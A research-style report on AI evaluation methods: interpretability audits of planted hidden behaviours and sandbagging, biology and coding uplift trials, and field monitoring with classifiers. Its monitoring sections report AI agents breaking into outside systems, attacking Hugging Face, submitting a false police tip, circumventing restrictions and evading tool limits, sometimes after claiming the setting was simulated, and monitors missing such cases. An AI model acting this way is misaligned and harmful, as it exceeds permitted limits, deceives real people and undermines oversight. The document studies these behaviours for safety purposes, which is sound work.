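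*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that auditors can use a model's neurons in place of trained tools for some tasks, which saves further training and labelling. Neurons steer models about as well as trained methods and have helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Fine-tuning also tends to reuse what neurons already do, so descriptions written for a base model should partly apply to its fine-tuned versions.

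The financial saving could be modest, since the tool in the Gemma example cost at most $2,900 to train, a fraction of the cost of staff time in a real audit. The saving would be larger for frontier models, and when testers have only days, skipping weeks of training could matter more than the money. But cheaper clues would not have helped the agent that had the programming features and still asked about puzzles.

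### Whether a clean audit is evidence of safety

A sceptic can say that an audit which finds nothing doesn't prove there was nothing to find. Nobody knows what a dangerous motive would look like inside a frontier model, and a tool that describes a model's internals in words may be unable to express some of the information there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, for example for a model with a secret trigger.

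Auditors can measure how often an audit catches flaws by planting some in models, a positive control that red teams mostly lack. If an audit catches a share c of flawed models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by 1 − c, the likelihood ratio.

| Audit | Catches | Evidence from one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Best AuditBench tool, all models | 58.0% | 1.3 bits |
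| Chat alone, all AuditBench models | 35.5% | 0.6 bits |
| Average AuditBench tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 0.4 bits |
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | 12% to 15% | 0.2 bits |
| Other internal tools, no training data | Under 3% | Under 0.05 bits |

So a clean audit is only weak evidence of safety. The developer in the earlier release example needed 1.5 bits of evidence to justify a release, more than any single run in the table provides. Repeating the run costs little when the auditor is a machine, but it helps less than the arithmetic suggests. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. More runs would soon find either of those, but would do little to find a behaviour that the tool can't reveal at all.

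The assumption of no false alarms is also optimistic. An AuditBench run counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, but a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. In the first stage of the underperformance game, the auditors flagged every innocent model and one of the two guilty ones, so the only model they cleared was guilty. With so few models, the error rates are very uncertain.

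Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a motive that emerged over the whole of training might be spread more widely. But a red team that sets out to fool auditors can disguise a flaw better than an accident of training would. Until somebody finds a real hidden motive and checks which tools would have caught it, the rates in the table could be too high or too low. The rates drop sharply on AuditBench's hardest models, which is a reason not to rely on the higher ones.

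Researchers disagree about how much stronger this evidence could become. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that people will understand the inner workings of AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems on which it can measure progress.

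### The case for letting auditors in

Outside evaluators can't use even weak interpretability tools if they can only chat with the model. *AI Radar #28*, a newsletter, quotes a proposal from Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing. They want evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. They also want a version in which evaluators can turn evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) up or down, and they want outsiders to have the same access as the developer's own staff. Apollo would benefit commercially from such rules, but its argument about evaluation awareness is sound, because a transcript can't show this awareness if it never appears in the model's output.

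The planted-flaw tests support some of these requests better than others. For measuring what a model can do, the evidence is clearest for permission to fine-tune. For finding hidden behaviour, freer ways of prompting produced the biggest gains, and they need more than an ordinary chat interface but not the weights. The case for access to activations is strongest when checking for unspoken awareness or explaining a failure that somebody has already noticed.

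Developers worry about theft and trade secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A developer could meet much of the demand for internal access by running the auditors' probes itself and returning the scores, but the auditors would then have to trust that it had used the right model.

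## Human uplift studies: slow, costly and hard to replace

Human uplift studies need participants as well as a model, unlike benchmarks, red teaming and interpretability audits, which need only a model. Detecting a small effect takes hundreds of participants.

### The Active Site trial

The largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

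Participants had five tasks and knew only what result each should produce. They had to work out the procedure and find the right materials and equipment themselves. The three core tasks model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used harmless materials and kept the steps separate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the models ran without their safety filters and that firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

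The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

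None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with people using AI succeeding about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without using a stricter significance threshold for each, so one significant result is modest evidence.

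After the main analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because a group that gets more people through the first step of a task tends to stay ahead at the later ones.

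The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four over a year, according to METR, which took part in it. It cost less than building LAB-Bench. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided some of the money and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. Participants with AI access got GPT-5 on study day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on study day 35. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session and almost 34 weeks after the first. With the 13-week half-life used earlier for findings about one version of a model, a finding about the models available on the first day would have lost 84% of its value by then.

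### What nine successes can show

The number of people a trial needs depends on the success rate without AI, p₀, and the success rate with it, p₁:

people per group = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here a depends on the risk of a false alarm and b on the risk of missing a real effect. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (its "power"), a is 1.645, b is 0.842 and (a + b)² is 6.18. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a rise of 15 percentage points takes about 63 people per group, detecting a doubling takes about 250, and detecting a 1.4-fold rise takes about 1,300. Smaller effects require much larger groups because the formula divides by the square of the difference in success rates.

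Active Site had planned for a much bigger effect. Its pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were far harder than expected. Given the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

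The result is still more informative than "not significant" suggests. Four of the nine people who completed the core tasks had AI. The table shows how likely that split would be for effects of different sizes, assuming a 6.6% success rate without AI.

| Success rate with AI | Chance that four of the nine had AI | Evidence against this effect, compared with no effect | People per group to detect it |
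|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 25% | None | Not applicable |
| 9.2% (1.4 times) | 18% | 0.5 bits | About 1,300 |
| 13.2% (double) | 9% | 1.5 bits | About 250 |
| 21.6% (15 points higher) | 1.9% | 3.7 bits | About 63 |
| 33% (five times) | 0.3% | 6.6 bits | About 25 |

The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success fivefold, and fairly good evidence against a 15-point rise. It is only weak evidence against a doubling and provides almost no evidence about smaller increases. A developer who would tighten safeguards only for a fivefold increase could act on this result, but one worried about a doubling would need a larger trial.

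Five successes among the 76 people working without AI are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If the rate is 3%, detecting a doubling would take nearly 600 people per group, while at 15% it would take fewer than 100. Anyone planning a repeat has a much better starting point than Active Site had, but could still badly misjudge how many people to recruit.

### Why the result surprised forecasters

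Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

If the true rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes in only about one in a million trials. The trial was therefore large enough to refute the typical forecast, even though it was too small to detect a doubling. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy. One likely reason the forecasts were too high is that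 models were already doing well on biology exams.

The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Assuming such an outbreak would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the trial would repay its $1.9 million cost if it led to a decision that cut the chance of one by two in a million.

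The same people expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, repeats of the same size will probably keep finding no significant difference, because distinguishing 11% from 6.6% takes about 510 people per group.

### Large gains on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for written and coding tasks, using models from the same period. The study tested 57 novices on questions from eight biology benchmarks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through written questions for two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long coding task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

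Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On the virology exam that SecureBio also gives to models, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

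This design takes far less of participants' time. Even if the ten question-answerers had worked full-time and every programmer had used all 13 hours, the total would have been about 4,100 hours, roughly a sixth of what Active Site scheduled. Effects are also easier to detect. Telling 5% from 17% takes about 80 independent answers in each condition, and one person can supply dozens, though answers from the same person are not fully independent. In the laboratory, eight weeks of work gave one result per person on the main measure.

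The written design doesn't test anything that happens after somebody has the right answer, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a sample is contaminated. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do things.

A written study can also end up measuring how faithfully people pass on what the model tells them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. They divide the score of people with AI by the score of people without it to get the uplift, and by the better of people alone and AI alone to get what they call synergy. Zhang and colleagues had such a condition. On a molecular biology exam, novices with AI scored 25.3% and models alone 49.2%, a synergy of about 0.5. The human made the result worse, so an ordinary benchmark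 run would have been a better guide to what a determined user could get, at a tiny fraction of the price. (On Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, people with AI did better than the best model alone.)

AI gave participants an advantage on every benchmark except a long virology design task, for which they received the key research paper. The researchers suspect that much of AI's usual benefit comes from helping people find such material. But a faulty prompt and model refusals also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation.

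### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that much of the failure had happened before the hands-on work. People had first read the laboratory result as a sign that hands-on skill was the obstacle, which would have remained with later models because they can't do the physical work either.

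The DNA task begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis looked at what people used in their final attempt and found that only 33 had chosen correctly, four of whom then used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

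The models had often given wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been 32% instead of 16%. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well in 2025 may also have been more careful in the lab.

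The trial's headline result is therefore out of date in a way the success rates could not have shown. Those rates would be the same whether the novices were clumsy or the models were wrong, and the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about the next model. The recorded conversations made it possible to tell them apart, at a small fraction of the cost of a second trial.

This supports part of an argument in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot of another laboratory study. After testing its protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. It also concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense", because nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such a study. That goes too far, because developers do decide whether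 to strengthen safeguards, and a detailed description can't show that AI made any difference without a comparison group. But when each participant costs $12,400, recording only who succeeded wastes most of the money spent on a trial.

### When people refuse to work without AI

An uplift study needs a group that works without AI, and such people are becoming hard to find in software. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

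METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up modestly.

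METR doesn't take these results at face value. More developers were declining to participate because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did participate said they kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One of them said of tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand.

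Developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, so the experiment understates the benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 60% on 40 others of the same length. The average saving is 30%, but if developers submit only the first 60, the experiment will measure 10%. More participants would not correct this, because they would hold back the same sort of task. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

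Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Lower pay saves money but makes a study less useful if the people who leave are the ones whose results matter most. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was working, so nobody could tell how long a task had taken.

Newer models had made the first result out of date, which is normal, but repeating the study did not fix the problem. The design that gave a usable answer in early 2025 could not give one a year later, because the participants had changed. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't select, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from choosing among tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

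*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how strict the rules for a control group now have to be. Its participants try to reproduce the results of published research papers, some with a coding agent and some, the control group, by hand. The control group is not allowed to read even the AI summaries that search engines display, so its members have to add a code to every Google query to suppress them.

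Laboratory trials are less exposed to this problem, since few novices habitually use AI for bench work, but it can still arise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants may use AI after hours or share information with people in the other group. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

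### Guidelines that pull in different directions

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles cover whether a study measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether AI caused the observed difference, whether the finding applies to other people and settings, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is openness, so that others can check the work. For new causal claims, the guidelines lower the acceptable false-positive rate from the usual 5% to 0.5%.

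Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm in safety research, so a study should keep the 5% threshold and have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Either standard would raise the price of a trial by about the same amount.

| Standard (one-sided test, 6.6% success without AI) | People per group for a 15-point rise | People per group for a doubling |
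|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 80% power | 63 | 250 |
| 5% false alarms, 95% power | 111 | 438 |
| 0.5% false alarms, 80% power | 120 | 472 |
| 0.5% false alarms, 95% power | 183 | 721 |

Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for decisions about safeguards, at least when a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary filtering. The stricter threshold suits scientific claims that others will build on. A study that met both standards for detecting a doubling would need more than 1,400 participants, over nine times as many as Active Site recruited.

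Vaccaro and colleagues also object to reporting "no significant difference" as if it showed safety. They want researchers to set the largest tolerable effect in advance, then test whether the real effect is smaller. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. Active Site's trial passes the test with a fivefold limit, because the upper end of the 95% interval for its main measure is 2.62 times the internet-only rate. It would fail if the limit were a doubling.

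Another guideline is to keep the AI model fixed throughout a study so that all participants receive the same treatment. Active Site deliberately broke this rule by giving participants GPT-5 partway through. This made the trial more realistic, since someone with bad intentions would also switch to the newest model. But the result reflects a mix of models, and the AI group had only four successes, too few to separate the effect of GPT-5 from that of the older models.

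### Novices, poor users and late results

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study, because even a large improvement would leave most of them unable to make a weapon, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It says specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new basic skills.

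The evidence on experts comes from written exercises. In one that Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, biologists with PhDs took the attacker's side in a catastrophic biological scenario and wrote plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. There seems to be no randomised trial yet of trained biologists doing laboratory work. METR would like researchers to start piloting one, and expects it to be much harder than a trial with novices. Experts are scarcer, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work could be dangerous.

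The novice trial is still useful, because there are far more novices than experts and because specialists disagreed widely before 2025 about what novices could do even without AI. The trial measured this. But it can't show that experts gain little from AI, and a developer who cited it for that would be misusing it.

Participants in these studies also use the models badly. Two in five people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to show the model what has gone wrong with a sample. A motivated attacker might spend months learning to use the models better, and other companies might build tools that make them easier to use. METR accepts that trials could underestimate the real danger for these reasons. But the participants had four hours of training in using AI, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Poor use is also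 part of what uplift studies are meant to measure. Newer models have been found to tolerate bad questions, so poor use is a reason to expect more uplift in future, whether or not it led studies to underestimate the danger in 2025.

The delay in getting results is harder to fix. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to past trials, so that researchers need a new trial only when the prediction is worrying or needs checking. This would be quick and cheap, but fitting the formula requires many trials, and only one large laboratory trial exists. The models in that trial had excellent benchmark scores but produced little measurable uplift, so that trial alone can't show how high scores would have to be before uplift appeared.

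The regular trials METR proposes would supply more data, and some of the cost would not recur because Active Site now has tested tasks and a scoring procedure. One internet-only group can also serve as the comparison for several models at once. Reusing the 2025 group's results in a 2026 trial would save more, but this would be risky because the new recruits might differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to the model.

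Even with a trial every six months, developers would have to wait for results, and safeguards also take time to build. METR says recent filters for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It advises companies to build and test such filters before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which result would lead them to turn the filters on.

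## Field monitoring: evidence from real use

Developers' users and staff produce the evidence for field monitoring every day, so developers don't have to recruit anyone. The difficulty is finding the few events that matter among millions.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most monitoring starts with a classifier, usually a small model that scores each conversation or action for signs of a problem. A live classifier scores the action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An offline monitor checks the transcript afterwards. It runs too late to prevent what it finds, but a developer can run it again over old records after learning of a new kind of problem.

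A classifier can only detect problems that somebody has already thought of. To find others, a developer can use a model to summarise conversations, remove personal details and group the summaries by topic, as Anthropic does with Clio. Staff can then learn what people use the model for without reading their chats. Clio protects privacy partly by hiding small groups, so it is a poor way to find one person planning an attack.

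Developers can usually study their own agents more closely than their customers' conversations, because they can keep a record of every action and the model's written reasoning. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's work, METR's first assessment of the risks from agents inside AI companies analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

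Outsiders see less of a model's real use than its developer does. Developers publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse and, more recently, about their own models' misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they mostly count incidents that journalists heard about. None of these counts can be turned into a rate without the number of conversations or tasks they came from. People harmed by a model are another source, and they sometimes notice a problem before the developer does.

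### What the alerts cost

Building the classifiers and record-keeping is a fixed cost. Unlike a benchmark, though, a monitoring system also has running costs for as long as the model is in use. Computing grows with traffic, and human review grows with the number of alerts. When a harm is rare, nearly all of those alerts are false:

share of alerts that are true = rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

where r is the true rate of the harm, s is the share of true cases that the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful one but also flags 0.1% of the others. A million conversations then produce one true alert and about 1,000 false ones. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or ten bits of evidence, which is a lot. It is still 99.9% likely to be false, because the harm was so improbable to begin with.

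The next table assumes that a reviewer takes five minutes over each alert and costs $100 an hour.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per million conversations | Review time | Review cost | Cost per true case if the detector catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 hours | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | $8,300 | $17,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 hours | $830 | $1,700 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50 minutes | $83 | $170 |

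A service with a million conversations a day and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would need more than ten full-time reviewers, at about $3 million a year. The computing could be much cheaper, at $200 a day if conversations average 2,000 tokens and a small classifier costs $0.10 per million tokens.

More common problems are far easier to monitor. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from the company's offline monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than two per million. If a monitor caught every case and had a 0.1% false alarm rate, reviewers would see ten false alerts for each true one at 100 cases per million (0.01%), and 500 at two per million. The published figures are upper limits on what the monitor found and don't include anything it missed.

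A second, more capable model can check the alerts before people do. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts, reviewers see ten false alerts per million conversations instead of 1,000. It will also dismiss some true ones. If each stage catches 80% of the true cases that reach it, the two together catch 64%.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human review would have taken 767,000 hours and cost $77 million. If a transcript averaged 10,000 tokens and the model cost $5 per million tokens, Claude's review would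 have cost about $460,000, while having it review all 481 million would have cost $24 million. A cheap first stage is therefore worthwhile even when it flags millions of harmless transcripts.

### What a clean record shows

By the rule of three, finding no cases in a million conversations limits the rate to about three per million, with 95% confidence, but only if the detector misses nothing. If it catches a share s of cases, then over n conversations

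upper limit on the rate = 3 / (n × s)

A detector that catches half the cases doubles the limit to six per million. The two-stage system catches 64%, which raises the limit to 4.7 per million, so its savings on review come partly from accepting a weaker conclusion.

The catch rate for real harms is hard to know because nobody has a list of the cases that monitors missed. According to URIBurner's summary, the rate was above 80% in METR's artificial scenarios, which would give a limit of 3.75 per million or lower. Anthropic tried its monitors on three of its real incidents. Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two. Catching three out of three is statistically compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, which would put the limit at about eight per million.

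Misses may also be concentrated in the worst cases. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, missed the incident that most worried the company. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was working in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. If a detector never catches a certain kind of misbehaviour, s is zero for that kind, and a clean record puts no upper limit on how often it occurs, however much traffic is monitored.

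The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. It included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to attack anyone, so the lower rate is almost no evidence of how Claude behaves when it does have an opportunity. A developer that reports a rate per conversation can make a model look safer by including more harmless traffic.

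Missing safeguards were a bigger problem than inaccurate ones in the year's most serious incidents. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack concludes that safeguards it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic's models were also running without the cyber safeguards that protect its public products. Evaluators have good reason to switch these safeguards off, because blocking a model prevents the test from measuring what it can do, but they then need another way to monitor the test.

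### How long problems go unnoticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

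On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and it told the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October (ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026)). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

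Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for violations of these instructions might therefore have let the tip through. Whoever wrote the instructions had not foreseen the problem.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |
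| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, on 28 September |

The affected company was by far the fastest source of evidence. Hugging Face reports that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Victims with security teams are good at detecting attacks, but many victims don't have a security team.

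Earlier warnings can also go unheeded. OpenAI said its teams saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Faster detection would not have helped much if nobody had the authority or time to act on it. After the attack, OpenAI planned to centralise its incident response as well as improve its alerts.

Anthropic found the January incident by luck. Its first search had missed a group of transcripts, which staff found only when they were collecting records to share with METR. The company had relied on an AI-led search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

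Haste also affected Anthropic's conclusions. On 30 July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' activations, it concluded that their reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. The early announcement was still worth making because other companies could check their own test environments, but a developer deciding whether to retrain a model would have wanted the September analysis.

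### Six days with the Hugging Face records

Each true alert may also need an investigation, and the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of the work involved. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

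They used roughly $400,000 of computing, or around $300 per transcript, all provided free by OpenAI. If all three worked eight-hour days at $100 an hour, their time on site was worth $14,400, so the computing cost about 28 times as much as their time. These figures leave out their writing time and OpenAI's spending on its own investigation.

The computing went to running AI agents, which did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without them, but that they had to trust the agents more than they wanted to. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

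The investigation was also meant to take only two days. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably overrepresented the agents that attacked. On the third visit it added a set of 1,196, covering agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they joined the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The extra visits led them to revise the report substantially, and they published it on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

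This case was unusually complicated, with about 700 agents in the attack. An ordinary misuse alert might take an analyst an afternoon. But the cost of handling a serious incident is unpredictable, and the work comes when the staff who understand the system are busiest, so a developer can't budget for monitoring from the number of alerts alone.

### Turning incidents into tests

Field evidence comes from real situations and stays current as models and users change, without anyone having to rebuild a test. Both advantages are expensive to reproduce in an evaluation. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model often recognised them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Nine months later,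 the model sent a false tip to a real police department, on a page that nobody had designed as a test.

Developers can bring some of this realism into testing before release by running a new model on records of past use. Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations, and OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks. Disasters are rare in real traffic, so replaying a random sample is better for predicting common failures than for studying rare ones.

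After a serious incident, a developer can rebuild the situation and run it many times. Anthropic made a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, like the exercises in its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. However, the rebuilt exercise lacked some of the realism that made the original incident so informative. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate may overstate the improvement.

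Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none of them combined mixed signals about whether a setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The new test covers that combination, but Anthropic thinks there are likely other gaps that no incident has revealed yet.

Researchers can also use incidents to create a rough comparison group, which field monitoring otherwise lacks. Anthropic restarted models from points within the incident transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns,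 so the original transcript alone would have given too favourable an impression of the model.

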